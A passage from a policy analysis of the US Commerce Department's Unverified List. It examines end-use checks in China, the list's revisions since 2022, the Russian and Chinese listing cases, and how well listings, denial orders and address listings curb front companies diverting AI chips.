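This conflicts with BIS's own account. Kurland told the Senate in January 2024 that China had not allowed a check for over two years before the policy change. That cannot be quite right, given the June visit and the nine Chinese parties that BIS verified and removed from the list the day it announced the policy. Seven of the nine had been listed only since February. Checks therefore resumed between February and October 2022, when the worst a company faced over a blocked check was being put on the UVL.

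The February listings may have been enough to restart the visits. The jump in WuXi's share price suggests that being on the UVL was costly for a large public company, and such a company has a reason to press the ministry for a visit and some chance of being heard. An easing of pandemic travel restrictions could also explain the timing. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the threat of the Entity List cannot have caused a visit in June.

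### The ten weeks after October 7

BIS added 31 more Chinese parties to the UVL when it introduced the new policy. Law firms disagreed at the time about whether the Chinese government's delays were the reason. Kurland's testimony largely settles the question, because he attributed 31 Chinese listings to a failure to schedule checks in time and called them a direct result of the policy. Suppliers who assumed in October that their customers had 60 days left were probably right.

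Those 60 days ended on December 6. That day, Alan Estevez, then the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told a Washington audience that the ministry had been "more forthcoming". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* also quotes him as warning that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before, and that success would depend on how long this one lasted.

Ten days later, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties after verifying them. A comparison of the names with the earlier rules shows that BIS had added 11 of them in October, 11 in February, and the other four earlier still.

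The 11 parties listed in October are the best evidence that the policy worked. BIS had listed them because it could not schedule visits, and it verified all of them within ten weeks. In the eight months before that, it had cleared only nine Chinese parties. The end of the pandemic does not explain the change well, because China began to dismantle its main restrictions only in December. The 11 parties listed in February are weaker evidence, since officials may have inspected some of them over the summer and finished the paperwork later.

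BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year and removed another 27 Chinese parties from the list in August 2023. BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) says the policy "led directly to the scheduling" of checks. According to the Inspector General, BIS approved almost four times as many post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the policy, as in the year before. But these are BIS's own approvals, so part of the increase may only mean that BIS asked for more visits. Travel to China also became much easier in 2023. The yearly total is therefore weaker evidence of the policy's effect than what happened in the first ten weeks.

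The policy probably sped up a resumption that had already begun, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Every revision since February 2022

The table covers the nine revisions that BIS appears to have made to the UVL since February 2022. "China" includes Hong Kong. The last column counts parties that BIS took off the UVL because they had been added to the Entity List.

| Date | Added | Removed as verified | Removed after joining the Entity List |
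|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2022 | 33: all China | None | None |
| October 7, 2022 | 31: all China | 9: all China | None |
| December 16, 2022 | None | 27: China 26, Pakistan 1 | 10: Russia 9, China 1 |
| March 24, 2023 | 32: China 14, UAE 5, Türkiye 4, Germany 2, and 1 each in Bulgaria, Canada, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | None | None |
| August 22, 2023 | None | 33: China 27, Pakistan 2, and 1 each in Indonesia, Singapore, Türkiye and the UAE | 2: both Russia |
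| December 19, 2023 | 13: all China | None | None |
| July 3, 2024 | 13: China 8, Türkiye 2, and 1 each in Cyprus, Kyrgyzstan and the UAE | 7: China 6, UAE 1 | 1: Russia |
| October 16, 2024 | 8: China 3, Germany 2, Türkiye 2, Pakistan 1 | 2: China 1, Saudi Arabia 1 | None |
| April 25, 2025 | 18: Finland 6, China 5, Türkiye 3, Kazakhstan 2, Italy 1, United Kingdom 1 | 4: China 2, UAE 2 | 1: China |
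| Total | 148, including China 107 | 82, including China 71 | 14: Russia 12, China 2 |

The 63 listings that Kurland's testimony gives for 2023 match the total for fiscal 2023, which includes 31 Chinese parties listed in October 2022 and 32 parties listed in March 2023. The table counts by calendar year, so its figure for 2023 is different. The locations of the March parties come from a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

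Most of the removals followed verification. BIS has verified and removed 71 Chinese parties since February 2022, 62 of them in the three rules between October 2022 and August 2023. Such removals then fell sharply, partly because BIS had already worked through most of the companies it had listed in 2022.

Checks continued after that. BIS's *Additions to the Unverified List* (2023) listed 13 Chinese parties, including an electronics plant in an industrial park run by Foxconn, the large contract manufacturer. BIS reported in *The Unverified List; Additions and Removals* (2024) that it had verified that plant and four of the others by the following July. A factory of that size can usually get off the list within months if its government lets inspectors in.

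The table also indicates how little BIS has used the list in Malaysia and Singapore, two of the main transit hubs for AI chips. In more than three years, BIS added one party from each country. In August 2023 it removed a Singaporean party after verifying it.

The list seems not to have changed between the revision of April 2025 and early August 2026, a gap of more than 15 months. The longest earlier gap in the table was eight months. BIS is unlikely to have run out of candidates, since it made over 1,500 checks in 2023 alone and even a small share of failures would produce some names each year. It has probably stopped nominating parties or is holding back the rules that would add them, though it has not announced either.

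The silence also hurts companies that cooperate. A Chinese manufacturer that passed a check in the summer of 2025 would apparently still be on the list, and its suppliers would still need UVL statements from it. The policy was supposed to reward companies and governments for allowing visits, but it has stopped doing so for now.

### How the threat worked against Russia

The End-User Review Committee added nine Russian parties to the Entity List on December 16, 2022, 70 days after the policy began. They included a regional branch of the state port company Rosmorport, a microelectronics company and a business security school in Moscow. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), BIS gave only one reason for adding all nine, the Russian government's sustained failure to schedule and facilitate checks. It did not accuse any of them of diverting goods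 or obstructing an inspector.

The formal consequences were severe. Suppliers now need a license to send the nine anything subject to the EAR and cannot use license exceptions, and BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial.

These entries show that BIS and the committee can complete the process quickly, but Russia was an easy case. The United States had already restricted much of its trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine that February, so few American suppliers still had an important customer to lose, and the other departments on the committee probably had little reason to object. A similar entry for a large Chinese manufacturer would cost American companies far more.

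In BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), Axelrod, the policy's author, cited the nine as evidence of "real consequences" for governments that block checks. There is no sign that these consequences changed Russia's behavior. BIS has removed 12 Russian parties from the UVL since 2022, all because they had been added to the Entity List and none because BIS had verified them.

Only nine of the 12 are known to have moved to the Entity List because of blocked checks. Two others joined it in June 2022, before blocked checks were a ground for listing, though BIS left them on the UVL for another 14 months. The last, EFO, joined in February 2024, a month after Kurland told the Senate that BIS had already moved every Russian company.

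### Yangtze Memory and the other Chinese cases

Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory chip maker, looks at first like a Chinese counterpart to the nine. BIS added it to the UVL on October 7, 2022, and to the Entity List on December 16, ten days after the second 60-day period ended.

According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), however, the departments on the committee saw a risk that Yangtze Memory would divert goods to parties already on the Entity List, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. BIS added that its reasons were "not related to the prevention of an end-use check". The deadline may have influenced the timing of the listing, but a visit would not necessarily have kept the company off the Entity List.

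BIS verified Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and removed it from the UVL on December 16. The same day, the committee added it to the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire US goods in support of China's military modernization. BIS had warned in the removal rule that verification does not prevent a later Entity List entry, but suppliers had little reason to expect both on the same day.

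Small Leopard, the Hong Kong company that was moved to the Entity List in October 2024, had obstructed checks itself. So the committee seems not to have moved any Chinese company to that list solely because its government blocked a check. This is not quite certain, because BIS can take more than a year to remove a party from the UVL after it is added to the Entity List.

Some Chinese companies stayed on the UVL long after their deadlines, so the threat's success probably doesn't fully explain the absence of such a case. BIS listed 64 Chinese parties in 2022. By the end of that year it had verified 29 of them and moved Yangtze Memory to the Entity List, which left 34. It verified at most 27 of those in August 2023, and none of the Chinese parties it removed later came from the 2022 listings. At least seven were therefore still on the UVL after April 2025, two and a half years after their second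 60 days began.

Some of the seven may have had a visit and failed to account for their goods, in which case the deadline no longer applied. But if the ministry was still refusing a visit to any of them, BIS did not enforce the deadline.

### Getting in and finding out

In December 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS that was much more critical of checks in China, where BIS had by then completed more than 130. WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* quotes the review's complaint about "the inability to conduct meaningful end-use checks".

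BIS and McCaul can both be right. BIS was counting how often its officers got in, and more visits on the same terms would not answer McCaul's objection. As summarized in Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, he objected that officers have less freedom in China than elsewhere, because the ministry approves each visit and the time limit is short.

BIS has not published the ratings for the 130 checks, but the removals suggest that many were favorable. Favorable ratings are reassuring if the ministry lets BIS visit every company it asks to see. If the ministry instead stalls on companies that would fail, officers will see mostly companies that pass, however common diversion is. To show which is happening, BIS would need to publish how many visits it requested, how many the ministry approved and how long each approval took.

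How much an officer can learn from a check also depends on the goods. Seeing a bioreactor filter installed in a drug factory tells the officer most of what BIS wants to know, but seeing a rack of AI servers with remote users does not. The good record with manufacturers and universities is therefore weak evidence of how well checks would work for AI chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) recommends that officials assume any militarily useful item sent to China will reach its military. On that assumption, checks hardly matter and BIS should refuse the licenses. The weakness of the visits is a good reason not to rely on them, but it does not show that every buyer diverts goods to the military. McCaul's narrower point about the terms of access seems sound, and BIS has not publicly rebutted it.

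### Whether China still has reason to fear the deadline

The deadline puts pressure on the ministry only if the ministry expects consequences for missing it. That expectation was reasonable in December 2022 but is much less reasonable now.

In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 Entity List additions the year before. They included the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT. The Trump administration had held off publishing the additions to avoid friction with Beijing.

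The report does not link any of these companies to a blocked check. But officials had judged them to be national security risks, which is a much stronger reason for listing them than a ministry's failure to answer a letter. If the administration will not list DeepSeek, it is unlikely to upset Beijing by listing a university that is still waiting for an inspection.

CSIS reports that the Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China more broadly after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The department also suspended the rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones, which had covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China and provoked Chinese retaliation.

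The pause is a political choice, and the administration could reverse it. BIS made 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025, the last in October, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS could presumably list the approved names at short notice if relations soured. Beijing therefore still risks new listings, but that risk depends on the trade truce as a whole, not on whether it schedules a particular visit within 60 days.

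BIS could still use the milder threat of a UVL listing, which needs no committee vote. It has apparently not done so since April 2025, six months before the Busan meeting, so the truce cannot be the only reason.

There is little evidence of how China has responded. The most recent public sign of a completed check on the mainland is the removal of PNC Systems, a company in Qidong, from the Unverified List in April 2025, and the visit could have taken place at any time in the previous 16 months. The Inspector General's count of approved verifications for China and Hong Kong fell by about a quarter in fiscal 2024, the last year it covers. In 2026, China introduced a system for reporting companies that accept unauthorized foreign inspections. This tightens the ministry's control over visits, but the ministry can still authorize them.

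China may be allowing checks to protect the truce, or it may have gone back to delaying them because delay no longer has consequences. BIS last published a count of its checks in China in January 2024.

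## Whether listing stops short-lived trading companies

The universities and manufacturers that waited for the Chinese ministry were easy to find and wanted to get off the list, but a trading company set up to buy AI servers for a hidden customer may close within a year. The UVL can stop such a company only if BIS lists it while it is still buying and if its owners cannot continue under another name.

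### The case for listing

BIS can list a company without proof of wrongdoing or another department's agreement, so it can list a front company simply because the company disappeared after delivery. To avoid being listed, the owners would have to keep an office open and staffed by someone who can account for the goods, which costs money and leaves records.

A listing also warns every distributor that screens its customers, including foreign distributors that BIS has never dealt with. In FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, Paul DiVecchio, an export compliance consultant in Boston, advises sellers who find a customer on the list to tell their export compliance officer and investigate the sale, and says that in some cases they may decide to refuse the business. A refusal would hurt a front company much more than having to sign the UVL statement, because the company can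 sign a false statement in minutes but may need weeks to find another supplier of scarce chips.

The threat of a listing might also have some effect before BIS acts. Owners who expect BIS to list their company have to keep changing names, and a new company has no trading history to show a supplier, which a seller of AI servers can treat as a warning sign. Some front companies may therefore be short-lived partly because of enforcement, though there seems to be no evidence on how many.

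### The case against

BIS usually makes its first check on a buyer of unlicensed goods after delivery. By then a front company may have passed the servers on. Listing the company can only affect its later purchases, and it may not make any.

The owners can also register another company. In Hong Kong or Singapore this can take as little as a day, though opening a bank account and winning a supplier's trust usually take longer. Unless BIS can show that the new name belongs to the company it has already listed, it has to start another check and can list the new company only if that check also fails.

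### How much a listing could stop

Suppose a front company would buy chips at a steady rate for L days, and BIS lists it T days after its first purchase. The listing can stop at most (L − T)/L of the company's purchases, and none if T is equal to or greater than L. For example, if the company would have bought chips for two years and BIS lists it after one, the listing can stop at most half of its purchases.

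The table shows this maximum for several lifetimes and delays.

| Company buys for | Listed after 120 days | After 180 days | After 365 days | After 540 days | After 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 67% | 51% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 84% | 75% | 50% | 26% | 0 |
| 3 years | 89% | 84% | 67% | 51% | 33% |
| 5 years | 93% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

All the lifetimes and delays are assumptions, because BIS does not publish how long front companies last or how long it takes to list a company after its first purchase. There is some evidence about the delay, and most of it supports the values on the right side of the table.

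Checks often start late. One specialist described to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General selecting companies from shipments about 12 months old. If BIS selects a company this way, T is already about 365 days before anyone asks for an appointment, and longer if the shipment was not the company's first. Another six months for the visit, the rating and the published rule would bring T to about 540 days. A delay of 120 days would require a specialist to notice the first purchase within about a month, an officer to visit within the next two months, and BIS to publish the listing a month later.

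Some approved checks stay unfinished for more than a year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of the 642 post-shipment verifications BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years were still open in the case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Officers had made most of the visits for the other 76, but specialists had not rated them and sent them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight of those for two years or more.

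BIS managers learned of the problem only from the auditors, because the case system does not alert anyone to an overdue check. These cases are the worst 15 percent, so they do not show the typical delay. The 23 missed checks also covered only about $1.75 million of goods in total, roughly the price of six AI servers. BIS would probably pay closer attention to a large chip order.

A more serious problem is that BIS appears to have made no new listings since April 2025. For a front company that first bought chips in May 2025, T had passed 14 months by mid-July 2026, however quickly the officer had visited. CSIS argues that the Entity List loses value when it stops growing, because procurement networks keep shifting to new intermediaries. This applies at least as strongly to the UVL, which BIS can use against intermediaries it knows little about.

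Even the percentages in the table are upper limits, because they assume that every seller refuses the company from the day it is listed and that no goods are already on their way.

#### When the company buys in bulk

The formula does not work for a company that places one large order and takes delivery all at once. BIS has no earlier purchase to check, so even a very fast listing comes too late.

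Deliveries in batches fall in between. Suppose a company orders 40 servers and receives ten on the first day and ten more after 90, 180 and 270 days. A listing on day 120 could stop the last two batches, or 20 servers. A listing on day 200 could stop only ten, and one on day 300 would stop none. An owner who understood this would ask for early delivery. If the company instead begins with a small test order to win the supplier's trust, BIS could stop nearly everything, but only if it lists the company before the large order ships.

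BIS needs to look at this kind of buyer before delivery, which the license requirement of November 2026 makes easier in five countries.

#### When the owners start again

The formula also treats each company separately, which makes the list look more effective than it is against owners who replace their companies. Suppose the owners buy through one company for T days until BIS lists it, then need G days to set up another and resume buying. If they repeat this indefinitely, the listings reduce their purchases by a fraction G/(T + G).

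| Time before each listing | Reduction if a new company takes 30 days | Reduction if it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 20% | 43% |
| 365 days | 8% | 20% |
| 540 days | 5% | 14% |

These inputs are assumptions too. If the owners register the next company before BIS lists the current one, the reduction could be zero. But the calculation leaves out the cost of starting again and the possibility that suppliers refuse an unknown customer. A supplier that takes three months to approve new customers slows such a network much more than one that takes a month, even if BIS lists companies no faster.

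### The 2017 revision and Ling Ao

BIS has dealt with this kind of movement before, in the case of Ling Ao, the Hong Kong company with three names and nine addresses. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List (UVL)* (2017), BIS added Xuan Qi Technology as another name for Ling Ao in April 2017, more than two years after the first listing. It also added three addresses after determining that the company was receiving US exports at them, bringing the total from four to seven.

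The revision shows one way BIS can respond to a change of name. BIS treated Xuan Qi as an alias of a company already on the list, so the restrictions applied to sales under either name. It did not cite a new failed check on Xuan Qi. This approach is useful when the same company trades under several names, or when BIS can link a supposedly new company to an old one.

But the revision also shows that the listing had not stopped Ling Ao from getting American goods. Some or all of those sales may have been lawful, and BIS did not accuse the company of a violation. Still, a seller who screened only for the listed names and addresses before the revision would have missed an order from Xuan Qi at one of the new addresses. BIS had last amended the entry in October 2015, about 18 months earlier.

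BIS said it published the revision without advance notice partly because a warning would encourage the companies to speed up their purchases, set up more aliases and change addresses. That is a good argument for surprise, but a company can take the same steps after publication and loses only the head start. Goods already on their way to Ling Ao's new addresses could also continue on the old terms if they left before May 8, 2017, a month after the revision.

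By the formula, Ling Ao should have been a good target because it was active for years and bought repeatedly. Even a slow listing could have stopped most of its purchases. But it was still receiving American goods in 2017, which suggests that the real effect of a listing can be far below the maximum.

### Who is on the list now

The Unverified List on eCFR had 186 entries in July 2026, with 185 different names because Piricas Trading has separate entries in Armenia and the UAE. The table also shows how many entries BIS has added since the start of 2023, shortly after the first AI chip controls, and how many names contain "electronic", "chip" or "components".

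| Location | Entries | Added since the start of 2023 | Electronics-related names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 66 | 19 | 15 |
| Mainland China | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Both mainland China and Hong Kong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Türkiye | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 39 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 186 | 67 | 19 |

A company's name is a rough guide to what it sells. Another 15 or so companies in Hong Kong have "Technology" or "Tech" in their names and could also be electronics traders, while at least one of the three on the mainland looks more like a manufacturer.

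Some of the 15 companies in the Hong Kong group have names that sound like those of electronic parts traders, including Lion Chip Electronics, E-Chips Technology and Selective Components. But BIS added 12 of the 15 between 2014 and 2016, long before it controlled AI chips. It added only Sunway Technology Electronics, Hongkong Delta Electronics and Skytop Electronics in 2023 or later.

The most likely chip traders on the mainland are perhaps five companies in or around Huaqiangbei, the electronics market district of Shenzhen: Shenzhen Bozhitongda, Shenzhen Mingxinyuan, Shenzhen Xianhexin Electronics, Hengye Technology and YXS Technology. BIS listed them between December 2023 and October 2024. Their location makes it plausible that they deal in chips, but BIS has not published which goods it tried to check.

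The list's entries are a poor geographic match for the AI chip trade. More than half are in mainland China or Hong Kong, where a listing adds little to the license requirement for advanced chips. Malaysia and Singapore, where a listing would have made much more difference before November 2026, together have only four. BIS may have checked few buyers in those two countries, or most of those it checked may have passed, but either way sellers of AI servers got very little warning about the region from the list.

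#### The same rooms under different names

Some Hong Kong addresses appear under one name and then, in a later revision, under another. There are at least five such cases.

| Address in Hong Kong | First listed company | Later companies at the address |
|---|---|---|
| Room 19C, Lockhart Centre | Boqur International, June 2016 | Swelatel Technology, April 2019; Emax Technology, December 2020 |
| Room 1907, Lee Garden One | Boson Technology, April 2019 | Fortune International Trading and Kenwoo International Trade, both December 2020 |
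| Flat 6, 20th floor, Mega Trade Centre | Suke Logistics, January 2015 | Sur-Link Technology, June 2016 |
| Unit C, 9th floor, Winning House | Globe Communication, June 2016 | Able Supply Chain, April 2019 |
| Room 2309, Ho King Commercial Centre | ZhongJie Electronics, June 2014 | HK Hengyu Storage Logistics, April 2019 |

The list would look like this if owners were replacing listed companies with new ones, but this doesn't prove that they were. A room may belong to a firm that provides a business address to many unrelated clients, and the later companies may already have existed when BIS listed the first. The dates also show only when BIS added the companies, not when they moved in or bought anything.

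If the companies in a room did share owners, the table shows that the owners kept buying after a listing, in some cases for years. But a supplier that searched the list for Room 19C in early 2019, before BIS had listed Swelatel, would have found Boqur and had a reason to ask questions. Because entries do not expire, the list has become a useful record of suspicious addresses, even where the companies have closed.

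The search has to be fairly loose, though. Swelatel and Emax each have a second address in Tower 2 of the Lippo Centre, one in Room 2107 and the other in Room 2017. The difference may well be a typing error, but software that looks for exact matches would treat them as separate addresses.

### Has BIS ever listed a known AI chip buyer?

Listing apparently does not stop short-lived trading companies, at least among those publicly known for diverting AI chips or for a serious risk of doing so. None of the seven companies that BIS moved against in November 2026 over the risk of chip diversion, including Megaspeed of Singapore, was on the UVL in July. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names them. BIS does not publish the goods behind each UVL entry, so one of the obscure Hong Kong or Shenzhen traders on the list may have bought AI chips without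 attracting public attention. The comparison would also miss any company that BIS removed before July 2026.

Three criminal cases from 2025 help show what a listing might have done. The details are allegations prosecutors made when they brought the charges.

#### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China without licenses. Prosecutors said the company was founded shortly after the October 2022 export controls. They alleged that the illegal exports continued until July 2025 and included more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

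BIS could not have put ALX itself on the UVL, because the list covers only foreign parties. An American supplier that checked the list when selling chips to ALX would not have found its name, however suspicious the company's history.

The customers it declared were foreign, however. According to press accounts of the criminal complaint, ALX named a customer in Singapore for a 2023 purchase, but a US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. Those are standard grounds for a UVL listing. Yet the only Singaporean company on the list in July 2026 had been there since 2016, so BIS does not seem to have listed the missing customer. BIS may have had a sensible reason, such as not wanting to alert the suspects, or it may be that no specialist nominated the customer, as happened with the missing Hong Kong company.

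The alleged exports went on for about 33 months. If BIS had listed the declared customer after one year, the listing could have affected at most about 64 percent of the exports, according to the formula. But ALX could have named a different customer on its next order, and if the first customer was fictitious, it could have done so without registering a company. The listing would mainly have helped a supplier that was already inclined to ask where its chips were going.

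#### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a real estate deal despite its name. Prosecutors said the conspiracy began in September 2023, that two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100 chips to China, and that law enforcement disrupted two later exports of more advanced chips.

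This is close to the bulk case. Janford was also an American company, so BIS could have listed only the foreign parties that received the goods. To have a chance of affecting the second export, BIS would have had to notice the first, send an officer to Malaysia or Thailand and publish a listing, all within about three months. Even then, the exporters would have had no interest in screening their customers, because they were allegedly part of the scheme. Investigators could stop the later shipments because they were looking into the people involved.

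#### The Singapore fraud case

The third case fits the UVL better because the buyers were outside the United States. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would ultimately receive their servers. The government said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. One man was charged over a 2023 purchase in the name of Luxuriate Your Life, a Singaporean company, and the other two over alleged conduct in 2024. The authorities said they had acted on an anonymous tip.

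If an officer had visited Luxuriate Your Life soon after the 2023 purchase and the company had been unable to show where the servers were, BIS could have listed it. The large American server manufacturers would probably have refused its further orders. A less careful reseller could still have supplied it after getting a UVL statement, which might have been as false as the original declaration. The listing would probably not have affected the 2024 purchases, which involved different defendants.

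#### Forwarders may be better targets

The freight companies that handle diverted goods may be easier to affect than the companies that buy them. A forwarder typically needs a warehouse, staff and other customers, so it cannot change its name as easily as a front company can, and it may handle shipments for several fronts over many years. Its L in the formula is long enough that even an 18-month delay is tolerable.

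BIS already lists freight forwarders. At least six of the Hong Kong entries have names that refer to logistics, forwarding or express delivery, and others are in Germany, Finland and Türkiye. A forwarder with mostly honest customers would have a strong reason to cooperate with BIS, because those customers might leave if it were listed. Listing would have less effect on a forwarder that works mainly for diverters, and an exporter involved in the diversion can always use another forwarder.

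## Choosing between the list and other measures

A BIS official who suspects that a trading company buys AI chips for a hidden customer has several options besides the UVL. The official should first find out whether the company's next purchase already needs a license. If it does, as most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore now do, BIS can refuse the application without listing anyone, as long as the licensing staff know about the suspicion. In that case, a same-day entry on the internal watch list may be more useful than a public listing months later.

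The other measures matter when the next sale needs no license, when the buyer could switch to another country, or when the buyer already has chips it might move.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Speed | Effect | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVL entry | An end-use check that failed for a reason outside the US government's control | Slow to start, because a check must fail first; BIS can then act alone | No license exceptions; a UVL statement for sales that need no license | A false statement or a new company |
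| Letter telling sellers that they need a license | An unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a restricted use | Days | A license for the sales described in the letter | A seller who did not get the letter |
| Temporary denial order | Reason to believe that a violation is imminent | Days, once BIS has the evidence | A ban on supplying the company with anything under the EAR, normally for up to 180 days | A new company, until BIS extends the order to it |
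| Entity List entry for the company | Specific facts showing involvement, or a significant risk of it, in activities contrary to US interests | Usually months; needs a committee vote | A license for all goods specified in the entry, which BIS often refuses | A new name or an unlisted affiliate |
| Entity List entry for an address | A high risk of diversion through the address | Usually months; needs a committee vote | The same, for every company that uses the address | Another room |
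| License requirement for a country | Diversion through the country, with no need for evidence about the buyer | Months or years | A license for nearly all buyers of the controlled chips there | Another country |

BIS does not publish typical times for these measures, so the speeds are estimates based on the steps involved and a few known cases. For the country requirement, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that BIS announced plans in May 2025 for extra chip controls on Malaysia and Thailand. The controls took effect 18 months later.

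### Stopping the next shipment

A letter is the best choice when BIS knows who is about to sell. BIS can tell an individual seller that it needs a license for specified goods or a specified buyer if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will be diverted to a use the EAR restricts. An official can give this notice by telephone and follow up in writing within two working days. In August 2022, BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia from sending its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, about six weeks before it published the first AI chip controls.

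Letters suit AI servers unusually well because few companies make the servers, so BIS could reach most of the large suppliers with perhaps a dozen letters. But a small distributor in Singapore with 40 servers in stock is not bound by a letter it never received, and it cannot find the letter by screening the buyer's name. Every seller can see a UVL entry, though the entry imposes little on the seller. It makes sense to use both for a buyer that has failed a check.

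BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which warn a seller about a customer without requiring a license. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List* (2024), the August 2024 additions included Chinese suppliers that BIS had already named in such letters. An official can therefore warn sellers while the committee is still considering a case.

A temporary denial order is much stronger. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one without first hearing from the company if BIS shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. A very likely violation can count as imminent even if BIS does not know when it will happen. BIS can renew the order and, when necessary to prevent evasion, extend it to parties connected with the company through ownership, control or business dealings. The order is therefore one of the few measures that can apply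 to the owners' next company without a new end-use check.

A failed check alone would not justify an order. But if investigators traced the Malaysian company's 12 missing servers to Shenzhen and learned that it had just ordered 40 more, BIS would have a good case for issuing one.

Unlike the UVL, a denial order can also cover an American company. BIS could have used one against a company like ALX Solutions if BIS had found evidence early enough. Axelrod said in December 2024 that a joint task force of BIS and the Justice Department had issued temporary denial orders against nearly 30 entities since February 2022. Those entities included freight forwarders, which are probably the best targets because they are harder to replace than front companies.

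### Listing an address

In June 2024, BIS began to list addresses as well as companies. It added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List because shell companies there were using multiple corporate identities for unlawful trade, according to Heinichen and Dulberg in *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*. A shell company exists mainly on paper, so its owners can easily replace it. If BIS lists the address, the license requirement applies to a replacement company at the same address from its first order.

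BIS added four more addresses in November 2024 (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). By December, there were 16 in total, in Hong Kong and Türkiye. Axelrod said the 16 had housed hundreds of shell companies that diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia.

These figures show why the method is appealing. If "hundreds" means at least 200, there were on average a dozen or more companies per address, and BIS would have needed a separate case for each company. But the $130 million is the value of the trade that led to the listings, and BIS has not published what happened to that trade afterward, so the figure is not evidence that the listings stopped it. The owners could have rented other rooms cheaply, although they would also have had to change their company records and explain the move to suppliers.

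Listing addresses may work less well for AI chips. The average was about $8 million per address, probably spread over many shipments of fairly cheap parts, while a single order of 40 AI servers can cost $12 million. A front company that places one such order leaves no pattern at its address for BIS to notice beforehand. Listing is more promising for a forwarder's warehouse or an office that supplies a series of front companies.

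Address listings can also affect honest tenants who share the premises. They make screening harder too, as industry officials warned in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily. A seller has to catch orders from every listed room without blocking every order from a large office tower.

In October 2025, BIS added three more Hong Kong addresses along with 26 entities, this time over trade with Iran, according to Kharon (2025).

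### Could the Unverified List cover addresses?

The UVL already contains hundreds of addresses, but each is part of a named party's entry, and an address alone has no bona fides to verify. To list an address without a party, BIS would have to amend section 744.15 of the EAR. It could do this quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it make such changes without first asking for public comment.

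A reasonable address-based rule would apply after BIS had looked for two different companies in the same room and found neither. Any later buyer using the room would have to sign a UVL statement, and sellers could not use license exceptions for sales to that buyer. A tenant that passed an end-use check would be exempt. Under this rule, one failed visit would not make every tenant suspect, and BIS would not have to start again each time a new company name appeared.

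The suggested rule might have let BIS act sooner at Room 19C of Lockhart Centre in Hong Kong, where it listed Boqur, Swelatel and Emax in turn. If BIS had failed to find the first two companies, the rule would have covered Emax from April 2019, 20 months before BIS listed it. A rule that applied after one failure would have covered Swelatel almost three years before its listing. This assumes that the later companies were already using the room, which the list does not show.

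Listing an address on the UVL would still have only a mild effect on each sale, because a front company could sign the statement and carry on. The listing would mainly warn sellers. If BIS has good evidence of diversion through an address, the Entity List is the better place for that address. The UVL would be useful where BIS has found only a series of empty offices, which is perhaps more common.

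### The Affiliates Rule and sister companies

BIS tried to solve a related problem in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule. Until then, the restrictions on a listed company normally did not apply to a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary as well. Under the rule, a company is automatically subject to the same restrictions if listed companies own at least half of it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) applies this to the Entity List and the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign military buyers. The rule also covers companies owned by certain parties under Treasury sanctions, but it does not cover the UVL.

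BIS (2025) adds together the shares of different listed owners and counts indirect ownership. A chip buyer is covered if one company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. It is also covered if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer. A significant minority share does not bring a company under the restrictions, but it is a red flag that the seller must look into.

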